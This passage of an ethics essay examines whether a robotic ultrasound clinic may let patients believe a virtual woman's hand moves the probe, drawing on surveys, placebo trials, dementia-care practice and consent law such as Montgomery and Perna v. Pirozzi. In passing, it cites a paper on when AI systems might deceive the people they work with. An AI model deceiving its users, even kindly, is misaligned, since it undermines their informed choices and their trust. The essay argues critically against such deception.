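| Falsely promising to catch a child who jumps into a pool | 29% | 18% | 33% (text only) |
| Letting an older adult win a board game | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Letting a child win a board game | 71% | 51% | 51% |

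Most answers were against deception when someone could get hurt, while opinion about the game was divided or favourable. Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by a person. There is some doubt about this conclusion, because acceptance was lower for the robot in all four written situations. The researchers also counted every answer separately, although each respondent gave several, so the majorities look more certain than they are.

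Age seemed to matter when the learner was calm and doing well. In the first survey, 30% of respondents would deceive the child at the pool but not the older adult with the pills, and only 8% would do the reverse. Both robot surveys showed the same pattern. There was no reliable difference when the learner was frustrated. But the child and the older adult were learning different things, so the activity could explain the result as easily as age. In the board game, where both did the same activity, age made no reliable difference in seven of nine comparisons, and the two exceptions were in opposite directions.

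In an earlier study, *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) put similar questions to 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts. When the learner was doing badly, the public was stricter about deceiving an older adult over pills than about deceiving a child over a game. The researchers asked the experts to apply five ethical theories, and under four of them the experts were also stricter about deceiving the older adult.

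In the surveys by Cruz and colleagues, the most common objection to falsely encouraging the older adult was that mistakes with pills can kill. The danger came from what the learner might do because of a false belief. A forearm scan carries little physical risk, but a patient who waited for the virtual woman to ease off would be in a similar position. Some respondents objected that letting the older adult win the game would be insulting and patronising. Patients might object for the same reason to an illusion meant to soothe them, however safe the scan was.

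### Wanting to be told about AI

In 2023, Platt, Nong and colleagues asked 2,021 US adults how true it was that being notified about AI in their care was important to them (*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2024). Almost 63% answered "very true", and about 5% answered "not at all true". Notification mattered most to people aged 60 and over, who averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.14 among those under 30.

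*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 72% thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about any use of AI in their care. This figure is higher than the one from 2023, but the questions differed, so it does not show that demand has grown. Of the respondents, 81% said a provider should tell them if AI analysed their medical scans, compared with 56% for scheduling appointments. Almost half (46%) did not know whether their own providers had ever used AI, so patients evidently cannot be relied on to notice it.

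The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports a national survey from November 2025 that distinguished between being told about AI and being asked for permission to use it. For clinical uses such as diagnosis and choosing treatments, 54% of US adults wanted their provider to ask permission each time, 32% wanted only to be told, and 14% wanted neither. A nurse who explained the virtual assistant and then started the scan without asking would satisfy the second group but not the first, who would presumably also want the chance to refuse.

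Smaller studies of patients found similar views, with more disagreement about choice. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a survey of 313 patients in an urban health system that serves people with few other options, 92% emphasised transparency and 82% emphasised oversight by clinicians. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* reports the views of 21 members of councils that advise hospitals on behalf of patients and families. They agreed strongly that all patients should be informed about how AI is used (4.48 out of 5), but were neutral about whether patients needed a way to opt out (3.33). They firmly rejected letting AI alone decide on treatment (1.38). Most of these advisers were highly educated, and their views may differ from those of other patients.

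Some patients do not want to be told about AI. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of the doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," and compared AI to a plumber's tools. Another wanted to know that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The plumber comparison is a fair argument against explaining every piece of software. It is a weaker defense of the virtual hand, because a customer who doesn't care which wrench the plumber uses might still object to being misled about who was using it.

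People with dementia also have views, which the story about Maria could not include. *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers* reports views on using AI to review a patient's medicines. One carer said an explanation from the doctor would win their trust. A person with dementia was happy for the doctor to use any system from Britain's National Health Service, because they trusted the health service to carry out regular checks. Neither agreed to be deceived, and their answers are a reason to ask patients with dementia what they want while they can still say.

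All these surveys asked about AI, and a notice that a clinic "uses AI" would tell a scan patient little about what moves the probe. Patients would probably also want to know about the motors and the operator, but this is an inference from their strong wish to be told about AI, since nobody asked them.

### Accepting an examination by a robot

Jenkinson, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptability of Automated Robotic Clinical Breast Examination*, found little reluctance to be examined by a machine. They told 155 women in the UK about a proposed robot that would feel for breast lumps. If it were as good as a health professional, 92.3% said they would definitely or probably use it, compared with 89.7% for an examination by a trained professional. Designers would have a stronger reason to make such a machine look human if most people would refuse to be examined by it.

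Some of these women liked the idea because no person would be present. One wrote that she would rather have a machine than a doctor examine her breasts, since it would "eliminate the feeling of embarrassment". A virtual woman who watched and appeared to touch her might spoil that advantage, even if she knew that the figure was a program. The Munich designers added a human figure to comfort patients, but they would need to check that it does so during intimate examinations.

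The respondents' other wishes were more practical. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated links to support from health professionals at 4.26 and constant updates during the examination at 4.08. Several worried that the machine might malfunction, and one asked for "a panic or immediate stop function". Most mentioned accuracy without prompting. A clinic could meet all these wishes without misleading anyone.

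The figure of 92.3% is probably too high for the general public. Jenkinson and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists for people interested in health research. Of these volunteers, 94% favoured more new technology in health care, and more than three-quarters had a degree. They had also seen the machine only in a drawing.

The smaller number of people who have had robotic scans are also positive about them. Zheng and colleagues scanned ten healthy volunteers in London with a robot that was not hidden by a virtual figure. All ten reported feeling safe and free of pain, and all strongly agreed that the staff had kept them informed. They were less enthusiastic about the robot's appearance, and only 70% thought it looked like hospital equipment.

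In *Validation of a tele-robotic ultrasound system for abdomen and thyroid gland explorations*, patients could talk to a radiologist who examined them remotely. Of 51 people who had an abdominal scan, 39 gave the highest score for feeling safe and 44 gave it for communication with the radiologist. Only eight agreed that they preferred the robot to a standard scan, while 18 disagreed. Patients can therefore feel safe with a robot and still prefer a person, and a clinic that measured only comfort would miss that preference.

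Patients may also arrive with mistaken ideas about medical robots. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026) surveyed 116 spine patients at a hospital in Los Angeles. Surgeons control these robots and use them mainly to plan operations and guide the placement of implants. Yet 69% of the patients thought a robot could perform most or all of the operation. Some may have been guessing what robots could do in principle, since the question asked how much "can be performed by the robot". Three of the 15 who had had robot-assisted surgery were unsure whether their surgeon had used a robot. In *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, a survey in the United Arab Emirates, only a minority understood that the surgeon controls the robot.

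These people overestimated the robot's independence, whereas a patient deceived by the virtual hand would underestimate it, so a clinic cannot assume that what patients have heard about medical robots will correct the illusion. Knowing the truth would not necessarily put them off. Watkins and colleagues found that 73% of the patients they surveyed had no preference about whether a robot was involved, if the surgery was otherwise identical and they trusted the surgeon. Among those who did have a preference, slightly more wanted the robot than wanted to avoid it. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* attributes the public's greater wariness of fully autonomous machines mainly to worries about safety and reliability. Evidence about safety would address those worries directly, whereas a virtual hand would only make the machine look less autonomous.

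### A hospital avatar in a nurse's uniform

In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (October 2025), Boumans, Cramer and colleagues showed two short videos to 165 people over 40 in the Netherlands, the UK and the US. In the videos, a virtual human on a screen answered spoken questions about hip surgery and about delirium, a state of sudden confusion that can follow an operation. A language model wrote the answers, using leaflets from a Dutch hospital. The virtual human wore that hospital's nursing uniform, a choice similar to the Munich assistant's doctor's coat, and the researchers asked participants about it.

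On a scale from 0 to 6, average trust was 3.92 when participants imagined being the patient and 4.31 when they imagined being a relative. Participants also rated how much five features of the display contributed to trust. They rated written captions highest, at 4.42, and the uniform lowest, at 3.43, which is still above the midpoint. Captions help people follow what the figure says without implying that it has any qualifications. If ultrasound patients would rate these features similarly, designers could remove the coat and lose little trust.

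The evidence for this is thin. Everyone saw the uniform, so the ratings show only what people thought had influenced them, and people could easily be wrong about that. Boumans and colleagues also found low scores for social presence (1.86) and emotional intelligence (1.53), which suggests that people trusted the avatar as a source of information but did not feel that someone was there with them. The Munich assistant's supposed attentiveness might therefore depend on conversation and apparent touch, which people watching a video do not experience. The avatar did not appear to operate anything, and the questionnaire did not ask whether participants found it deceptive or who they thought was in control.

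### Why onlookers' approval is not enough

The people who approved of the lie to Maria knew that her husband was dead, so they could weigh the comfort against the falsehood, which Maria could not do. A survey that described the virtual hand and asked whether it was acceptable would have the same limitation. Respondents would know that the motors were moving the probe, so they would be judging a deception that could no longer work on them. They would also be giving up someone else's right to know and would lose nothing themselves.

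Asking people what they would want for themselves is better, but a majority preference does not show what a particular patient wants. Suppose 90% of people said they would rather enjoy the illusion without an explanation. A clinic that followed the majority would mislead the other 10% about something they had said mattered to them, and the percentage would not show which patients they were. The clinic could find out by asking each patient, because the patient is awake. The question would have to be general, such as how much she wants to know about the equipment, because describing the illusion in detail would explain it.

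Majority support for disclosure also calls for some caution. Survey respondents can easily say yes to more information because they do not have to sit through the explanation. More than half of the respondents in the survey by Yam and colleagues wanted to know if AI scheduled their appointments, but it would be strange to conclude that a clinic wrongs a patient by not mentioning its booking software. What a clinic should tell patients also depends on what could go wrong if they are mistaken, which most respondents cannot judge.

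Surveys are much better at showing what people expect. This helps determine both whether the hand deceives them and which facts are material. Researchers could show people who know nothing about the Munich system a recording of what the patient sees, then ask who is moving the probe and who would notice if it hurt. If most viewers named the woman, a clinic could hardly claim not to have foreseen the mistake. The researchers could then explain how the system works and ask the same viewers whether they would have wanted to know this before agreeing to a scan.

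## Arguments for and against a comforting false impression

Suppose a clinic uses the virtual-reality display without explaining it, and two patients come to believe that a sonographer elsewhere is guiding the probe through the virtual woman. Ruth badly wants the scan but is frightened of machines. Because she thinks a person is guiding the probe, she relaxes and sits through it. Clare also has the scan, but she would have waited three weeks for a human sonographer if she had known that motors were moving the probe. Nobody has told either of them anything untrue, and both scans produce good pictures. Has the clinic wronged either of them?

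### What the illusion might achieve

If fear makes Ruth tense her arm or stop the scan, the doctor may get poor pictures or none, and miss a disease. In a region with few clinicians, her alternative may be a long journey or no scan. Defenders of the illusion can also point out that human carers routinely manage their patients' impressions. For example, a sonographer hides her worry and says "nearly there" a little before it is true.

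Isaac and Bridewell, whose account of deception Danaher adapted, defend trades of this kind. As Danaher explains their view, the purpose behind a deception is sometimes ethically better than the norm of conversation it breaks, and should then take priority. In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Isaac said that people usually call an act deceptive only if they already disapprove of it. If the word covers any act intended to misdirect someone, kind examples are common, such as praising a colleague's haircut. Isaac also imagined a murderer asking a robot where his victim is. The robot might save the victim by lying, but staying silent might not be enough.

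The colleague will do nothing important because of the compliment, and the murderer has no right to an answer. Ruth and Clare, however, have a strong claim to know what is happening to their bodies, and they may act on what they believe. Isaac and Bridewell do not hold that every good purpose justifies a false impression, so a clinic that relies on their argument must still show how much good the illusion does. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly considers it problematic for machines to pretend to care unless the gain is large enough.

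Deception can sometimes bring a physical benefit. Cruz and colleagues cite a rehabilitation machine that understated its users' effort. The users, unaware of this, tried harder and recovered better. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit for the virtual hand. The Munich heartbeat recordings showed no reduction in stress, and no study has compared how many patients finish a scan with and without the illusion. The argument about access mostly supports using the robot. It supports the illusion only if patients would refuse a robot they could see, and almost all the patients ARTHUR scanned in Düsseldorf were willing to come back.

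Defenders could fairly reply that these figures come from people who agreed to a robotic scan, while the illusion is for the few who would not. But suppose that five patients in every hundred would abandon the scan if they saw the robot and would finish it under the illusion. A clinic that gave everyone the unexplained display would help those five but would also mislead the other 95, who would have finished anyway or, like Clare, would have chosen something else. The clinic could instead offer the display only to patients who say they are frightened, but it would then already be talking to them about their fear and would need a reason not to explain the display as well.

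The comparison with tact is more persuasive, because hardly anyone wants a sonographer to announce every doubt. Still, a sonographer who says "nearly there" too early slightly misleads the patient about a minute or two, and she really is holding the probe. Designers can give the assistant a gentle voice and a patient manner without making it appear to hold the probe. They might answer that the sense of somebody holding the probe is exactly what soothes people. That may be true for some patients, though the Munich trial did not isolate this effect.

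Bridewell also argued in the interview that nobody forces us to believe what we are told, because we evaluate each message by its source, context and content. But a patient in virtual reality can see nothing to check the picture against, and the picture comes from a clinic she has good reason to trust, so she could evaluate all of this carefully and still get it wrong.

### Matthias's four criteria

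In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) seeks a middle position between forbidding and excusing robot deception. He considers people who know little about robots and so are likely to misunderstand what one can do. He analyses how deception affects trust and autonomy, and concludes that it is permissible if it meets four criteria, and in some cases even "morally indicated". In *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) summarise the criteria as requiring that the deception be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, lead to no harm and be transparent.

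The illusion could be in Ruth's best interests if she needs the scan and could not get through it otherwise. If a conversation or a nurse's hand on her shoulder would calm her equally well, the deception adds nothing for her, and the clinic may benefit most because it saves the nurse's time. Whether the illusion is in Clare's best interests depends on how urgent her scan is. A three-week wait might be dangerous if her doctor suspects a blood clot, but harmless if the scan is routine.

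Ruth's case shows how a deception can meet the requirement that it increase autonomy. Fear is keeping her from something she has chosen, and the illusion removes that fear. Clare's case fails this test because the display kept her from taking an option she preferred. The clinic cannot tell the two women apart by watching them, since both sit quietly.

Whether the illusion meets the requirement of no harm depends on what happens when something goes wrong, so a clinic can't judge this from the scans that go well. The illusion may harm nobody if the scan is painless and a member of staff is watching. But if the probe hurts and Ruth asks the virtual woman to ease off, the harm comes directly from her false belief that the woman controls the robot.

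Transparency is the hardest criterion to meet, because people who understand a deception are no longer deceived by it. One reading of the criterion is that patients must know about the illusion, so Ruth would still see the hand, but the nurse would have explained it to her first. A weaker reading is that only doctors and regulators must know how the display works, which would help them supervise it but would not help Clare.

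A clinic could also be open about a false impression before and after creating it. A case study from Santa Clara University considers whether doctors may give sugar pills to a psychiatric patient who wants treatment for syphilis, while claiming that the pills are medicine. It suggests, among other things, asking the patient while he is stable whether temporary deception could ever be justified, and telling him afterwards if it happens. An ultrasound clinic could likewise ask patients when they book whether they would accept learning how some of the equipment works only after the scan. Patients who agreed would have had some say in whether they were misled, but they would also arrive expecting a surprise, which might not calm them.

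Without an arrangement of this kind, the unexplained display does not meet the transparency requirement for either woman. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* offers a more lenient rule, which permits benign deception if it leads to better outcomes and does not breach trust. But applying the last condition requires already knowing whether the display breaches trust, which is the question in dispute. Clare would probably say that it had breached hers, and the clinic would find this out only by telling her the truth about the display.

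### Whether a false belief can serve the patient's own choice

Philosophers disagree about why deception threatens autonomy, so the objection that the illusion bypasses the patient's choice needs care. In *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, Pugh (2015) describes two explanations. James Taylor emphasizes control, arguing that a decision is not fully mine if someone secretly shaped the information I relied on in order to get me to make it. Suzy Killmister emphasizes effectiveness, arguing that false beliefs undermine autonomy when they stop people from achieving their own ends, even if nobody tricked them. For example, someone who wants cake but opens the wrong cupboard and takes a roll of dog food isn't doing what she set out to do.

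The illusion undermined Clare's autonomy on both accounts. The clinic shaped what she saw so that she would accept the robot, and she got a kind of scan she did not want. Ruth's case is different. Pugh argues that a false belief need not damage a person's autonomy if she needs that belief to pursue an end she has chosen for herself. If Ruth had decided on the scan before she saw the display, the illusion only helped her carry out her decision.

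This is the best argument for deceiving Ruth, but it requires the clinic to know that she could not manage the scan with an honest explanation, and it can hardly know this without having tried one. Because Ruth is awake, she also keeps deciding throughout the scan whether to let the probe continue, and the illusion influences each of those decisions. Even if she chose the scan freely, the clinic is shaping the information she would use to decide whether to stop it.

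A patient may not notice any loss of control. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) points out that how much autonomy people feel they have may not match how much a machine takes from them. The Munich assistant waits for the patient's command before the scan begins, which is courteous and gives her a real choice. Waiting for her command could also make her feel that she is directing a person who will keep responding to her, although the February 2025 assistant could not adjust the scan for her.

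A defender might say that patients never know everything about their treatment and don't want to. Doctors once took this view very far. The physician Oliver Wendell Holmes, quoted in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), wrote that a patient has "no more right to all the truth you know" than to all the medicine in your saddlebag. That paper, which considers when AI systems might deceive the people they work with, calls its own position "similarly patronizing". It also raises the question of what patients are consenting to if the doctor will not reveal the whole truth, which is a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

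Holmes was right that nobody needs all the truth. Ruth can do without the formula that sets the stiffness of the robot's arm, and she can ask if she wants to know it. But the unexplained hand gives her a false belief about what controls the robot, so it doesn't occur to her to ask. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of research on therapy chatbots, reports the argument that patients have a right to know with whom they are interacting. One of its examples is Koko, a counselling app that offered support from peers but used ChatGPT instead. A user of Koko could have received excellent advice and still reasonably objected that it was not the help she had asked for.

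### Placebos that patients know are placebos

Medicine has a long history of comforting false beliefs, and placebos are the best-studied example. A placebo is a treatment, such as a sugar pill, that the doctor believes has no direct effect on the patient's condition. In a survey of British general practitioners that Pugh discusses, 12% had prescribed a pure placebo at least once, and 97% had used an "impure" one, a broad category that includes unnecessary examinations and drugs with no specific effect on the patient's illness. About 82% thought placebos were unacceptable if they involved deception. Yet fewer than one in ten of those who used them told patients what they were getting, and around half said something like "this therapy has helped many other patients".

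That sentence is true, but as Pugh points out, a patient will naturally infer that the treatment contains something that works, and the doctor probably wants her to. The virtual hand can lead patients to a false conclusion in much the same way, without anyone saying anything false. The survey suggests that well-meaning professionals can regularly mislead patients this way while sincerely disapproving of deception.

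Pugh still thinks that deceptive placebos can be permissible, but he says his conclusion depends on the assumption that placebos work best when patients don't know they are taking them. Researchers have since run many trials of open-label placebos, which doctors give to patients while telling them that the treatment contains no active ingredient. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 of these trials, with 4,648 participants in total.

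| Group or outcome | Average benefit, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| People with a diagnosed condition | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Generally healthy people | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| What people reported about themselves | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective measures of the body or behaviour | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

People who knowingly took a placebo felt somewhat better than people who did not take one, but there was no clear change in their bodies or behaviour. *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a trial of 120 migraine patients, 58 of whom were given openly labelled dummy pills twice a day for three months in addition to their usual care. The pills did not significantly reduce the number of days with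 headaches, but the typical score for how much pain interfered with daily life fell from 22 to 15 with the pills and from 20.5 to 20 without them. In the pill group, 47% said they had improved, compared with 24% of the others.

These results weaken the assumption that comfort requires a false belief. If a sugar pill can make people feel better when they know what it is, Ruth might also relax when she sees a hand she knows is only a picture. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Danaher describes an argument by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel that humanlike cues set off emotional reactions immediately, even if the person doesn't believe there is a mind behind them. The Munich volunteers' comments about the hand also suggest that a false belief may not be necessary.

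The evidence has limits that matter for an ultrasound clinic. Fendel and colleagues left out comparisons with deceptive placebos, so a secret placebo might still work better than an open one. Participants knew whether they had received the pills, which could have affected what they reported, and only two of the 60 trials had a low risk of bias. The clinic also needs Ruth to keep still and finish the scan. Open placebos have shown no reliable effect on objective measures, so she might feel better about the scan and still pull her arm away.

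The explanation given with the pill may also matter. Most trials encouraged people by telling them that the placebo effect is powerful and that the body responds automatically, so they needn't feel positive about it. Trials with some element of this explanation found a benefit of 0.38, compared with 0.11 in trials without it, though the difference could be due to chance. A nurse might say, "Her hand isn't moving anything, but some people find it calming even though they know that." The Munich volunteers' comments support that statement, but they don't justify promising Ruth that it will work for her.

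The comparison with placebos fails in a way that counts against the illusion. A placebo helps only through the patient's belief, so a doctor who reveals it puts the whole benefit at risk. An ultrasound probe collects the same echoes whatever the patient believes, so an honest explanation risks only the additional calm and, for patients as frightened as Ruth, the scan itself. The illusion can also cause harm faster, because a mistake about who is holding the probe can matter within seconds, while someone who mistakes a sugar pill for a drug may put off better treatment, a serious harm but usually a slow one.

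Clinics hope that concealing what really controls the robotic hand will help frightened patients finish their scans. If explaining this to patients led to as many finished scans as clinics hope for, nobody would need to test concealing it.

### Comforting lies in dementia care

Carers sometimes lie openly to people with dementia, and many professionals defend the practice. Cox and colleagues call it therapeutic lying, which means lying for the benefit of the person receiving care rather than the carer. If a resident asks where her dead mother is, a carer may say that her mother will come tomorrow. Carers also lie to get residents to take medicine or to prevent aggression.

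The case for a comforting false impression depends on how far the illness has advanced. In the early stages, carers are advised to keep the person in touch with reality, for example by mentioning the year or the weather. Later, the truth may cause grief that the person cannot work through or remember, so each correction brings the same bad news again. In a doctoral dissertation on deception in caregiving, Rosalind Abdool treats deception as wrong unless something outweighs it. She would allow it in very rare circumstances, often when a patient is declining significantly with no chance of recovery and no plausible alternative offers a better balance of benefit and harm.

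Most people who come for an ultrasound scan are in a very different situation. Ruth can understand a two-minute explanation and remember it until the scan is over. The truth about the motors may worry her, but it isn't news of a death, and she can act on it, for example by asking for a nurse to stay beside her. The display also creates a mistaken belief that the patient did not have when she arrived, whereas a carer who tells a resident that their mother will come tomorrow is often going along with a mistake the resident has already made.

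The arguments are much more evenly balanced for a patient with advanced dementia who needs a scan. If she takes the virtual woman for a kind sonographer, correcting her repeatedly might only frighten her. But a good carer chooses a lie for one person at one moment and watches how that person reacts, whereas the Munich display shows every patient the same hand. Cox and colleagues note that a therapeutic lie may work less well each time, so that carers have to find new ones, and that a robot would somehow have to recognise who needs deceiving and who needs the truth. Staff and family who know the patient would have to make the decision, and someone would have to stay in the room because she might not remember the stop button.

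Carers also have gentler methods, such as distraction. Researchers in Norwegian nursing homes saw staff showing photographs to residents who were being washed. A photograph can hold a person's attention without making her believe anything false, and a headset could do the same by showing a garden or a film. For some patients, this might provide most of the comfort of the virtual woman without confusing them about who is holding the probe.

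Carers deceive people partly because they are short of time, and Cox and colleagues find this harder to defend than lying to spare someone distress. The same concern applies to robotic ultrasound, since a shortage of trained examiners is one of the main reasons for building the robots. If a clinic uses the illusion because no one is free to sit with a frightened patient, it makes her bear the effects of the shortage without telling her.

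Acceptance may grow with experience. Cox and colleagues cite a study of robot pets in nursing homes, in which people worried beforehand that residents would take the pets for real animals, but most were comfortable once they had seen them in use. Other professionals remain uneasy. "I am an unbelievably honest doctor," said one interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, who felt that using robots somehow deceived people. Staff in *What helps, what hinders?*, a focus group about a robot for dementia therapy, objected to the reverse of the Munich illusion. A hidden person was controlling the robot, which the staff considered deceptive, and they wanted residents to be able to see that it was not acting by itself. Their objection suggests that people are bothered by being wrong about who is in control, whichever way they are wrong.

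### What happens if the patient finds out

Ruth might learn the truth from a friend, a news story or the university's own publicity about its avatar. Most of the research that Cruz and colleagues reviewed found that people who discover a robot's deception think worse of it, trust it less and are less willing to deal with it again, though one study found no such effect. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* warns that the damage to the relationship may be irreparable if a robot has concealed an ability, but adds that little empirical work exists on the subject. Some patients might be amused to find out about an illusion like Ruth's, but nobody has studied how they react.

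A defender could go further and argue that kind deceptions sometimes build trust. Sætra cites experiments in which they did, at least in certain games. He also distinguishes trust in a person's goodwill from trust in their honesty, which helps explain how Ruth could believe both that the clinic meant well and that it doesn't always tell her the truth. A clinic loses more than it gains this way, because patients depend on its honesty when the news matters. If the clinic later tells her that a lump is nothing to worry about, she may wonder whether it is deceiving her again to be kind.

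Sætra makes a similar point about white lies. If I always tell my partner that an outfit looks good, my opinion of outfits stops being useful, even if our relationship is otherwise fine. An assistant who is always calm and always says the scan is going well would likewise stop being a useful source of information, at least for patients who had noticed the pattern.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* notes that the philosopher Sissela Bok has called attention to the cumulative harm of such practices. Each clinic gains a calmer patient, but the loss of trust spreads to other clinics, including those that explain their robots properly. This is a reason to judge the illusion as a general practice, since one secret scan might do more good than harm, but a thousand would make discovery almost certain.

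Honesty can also reduce trust. Cruz and colleagues mention research in which people trusted a robot less after it merely suggested that it could lie. A nurse who announces that "the display contains an illusion" might therefore make patients suspicious of the scan itself. She would probably do better to say plainly what moves the probe and who can stop it.

### Relying on someone who is not there

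Misplaced trust is one of the harms of deception that concern Sharkey and Sharkey. When a machine seems to understand people, its users may give it responsibilities it cannot meet. In the ultrasound case, if Ruth believes that a sonographer is watching her face, she may grimace and wait for the sonographer to notice her pain. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robots that coach older adults, lists mistaken beliefs about what controls a device as a separate type of deception. Its examples include people who think a real physician is reading their messages to a chatbot.

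The best reply is that a responsible clinic would have a real operator watching every scan. Ruth would then be right that a competent person is looking after her, and wrong only about what is moving the probe. This supervision would remove most of the danger if the operator could see her properly and was not supervising several other patients at once. But it would also remove much of the need for the illusion, because the nurse could truthfully tell Ruth that someone is watching and can stop the robot immediately. If that didn't reassure her, it would be worth finding out why before hiding the robot from her.

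If the probe bruises Ruth's arm, she may complain about the sonographer she imagined. If the clinic also employs a sonographer who runs remote scans, her complaint could be held against someone who was not working that day.

Her mistake does not change who is responsible. Sætra argues that a human is always responsible, because a robot can be a tool of deception but not its author, even when its complexity obscures the people behind it. Sharkey and Sharkey would hold developers and sellers partly responsible for a harmful deception they should have foreseen, even if they didn't intend it. They take the phrase "foreseen but not intended" from Matthias. A defender of the display can fairly say that an investigation would soon find the real cause in the robot's records.

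But an investigation often begins with what the patient says. If a patient complains that "the woman pressed too hard", a busy manager might adjust the assistant's manner or apologise for a member of staff, whereas if the patient said the robot pressed too hard, an engineer would check the force setting before the next patient sat down.

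## Consent, professional rules and law

Clare's scan went well and did not injure her. Her complaint would be that a robot performed it when she had agreed to a scan by a person. Courts have dealt with similar complaints, mostly about surgery and childbirth, by asking what the patient needed to know beforehand and whether her agreement covered what happened.

### Is the missing hand a material fact?

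In Britain, the leading case on what doctors must tell patients is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not warn her, and the baby was severely injured. The obstetrician testified that she did not mention the risk because most diabetic women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests.

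A doctor's duty to disclose used to depend largely on what other responsible doctors would have disclosed. The court replaced this with a test based on the patient. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk and of any reasonable alternative or variant treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

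The court was discussing risks of injury, and having a motor move the probe is not an injury. But a scan by a human sonographer is a reasonable alternative to a scan by a robot, and Clare can't compare the two if she thinks a human is already scanning her. The absence of a human hand also affects what she should do if the probe hurts, because the February 2025 system will not respond if she asks the virtual woman to ease off. A bruised forearm is a minor risk, but the court said that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages" and depends partly on the alternatives available.

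Judging by their wish to be told about AI, most people would probably want to hear "a motor moves the probe, and my colleague over there can stop it", which takes five seconds to say. A clinic could object that reasonable patients care about good pictures and a safe arm, not about what pushes the probe, and that the court warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information. That is a fair argument against explaining the robot's force controller, but a poor one for leaving out such a short explanation.

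A court applying this test would probably find the fact material for a robot that few patients have encountered, at least where a scan by a person is available. That could change if robotic scans become as common as automatic blood-pressure cuffs. A reasonable patient may then stop caring what moves the probe, though she will still need to know who can stop it. Even then, the part of the test about the particular patient would protect Clare if she said when booking that she wanted a person, because the clinic would know that it matters to her.

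The clinic might instead rely on the therapeutic exception, which lets a doctor withhold information about a risk if she reasonably considers that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. Ruth's fear of machines alone falls well short of this, unless perhaps panic could bring on a dangerous heart rhythm. The UK Supreme Court also said that doctors must not use the exception to stop a patient making a choice the doctor disagrees with. A clinic that hides the robot because patients would otherwise ask for a sonographer has the same reason as Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician, and the court rejected it. The exception also covers only withholding information about a risk, but the virtual hand shows Ruth something untrue.

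Clare might still get no compensation under *Montgomery*. It was a negligence case, and a negligence claim normally requires an injury that proper disclosure would have prevented. Clare would have chosen differently if she had known, but her arm is unharmed.

### When someone else performs the operation

American law on "ghost surgery", in which someone other than the agreed surgeon operates, is closer to Clare's complaint. In May 1977, Thomas Perna signed a form authorising a urologist, Dr Pirozzi, to remove kidney stones. Pirozzi was off duty on the day of the operation, and two colleagues from his group practice performed it. The group usually decided who would operate just before surgery, but nothing indicated that Perna knew this. The following month, complications brought him back to hospital, and he learned that Pirozzi had not operated.

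In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial because the trial court had wrongly excluded evidence. The judges said that if Perna's account was right, the surgeons who operated would have committed battery, which means touching someone without consent, even if the operation was "performed skillfully and to the benefit of the patient". A patient can recover at least a token sum for battery without proving any injury, and a jury can add compensation for the distress of finding out later. Pirozzi would instead have broken his duty to a patient who had relied on him to operate.

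The Pernas did not claim that Mr. Perna would have refused the operation if he had known more. On this reasoning, a patient could have a claim even if she would have accepted the robot. A kind motive would not help the clinic either, since the New Jersey Superior Court later read *Perna* to mean that a substitute doctor is liable for battery even if the doctor had good intentions.

The American Medical Association (AMA) used to call substituting one surgeon for another without the patient's knowledge or consent "a deceit". In its current rule, *Substitution of Surgeon* (2022), the AMA says more mildly that doing so risks compromising the trust between patient and physician. The surgeon must still tell the patient that other professionals will take part, say whether they will do so under the surgeon's personal supervision, and obtain consent. The AMA offers its code as ethical guidance, not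 law.

According to a 2008 report published with the rule, a physician who delegates part of a procedure should generally take part while supervising. If a trainee performs the procedure without the supervisor taking part, the patient "should be fully informed of this fact". An operator who sits across the room while the robot's arm follows its path is also supervising without taking part. The rule covers surgery by trained professionals, so it applies to a scanning robot only by analogy, but the reason for telling the patient is the same.

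The LSU Law Center's *Ghost Surgery* points out that surgery is unusual among treatments because the patient is unconscious, so one surgeon can replace another without the patient knowing. The virtual-reality display makes a similar substitution possible while the patient is awake, whereas in augmented reality the substitution is at least partly visible.

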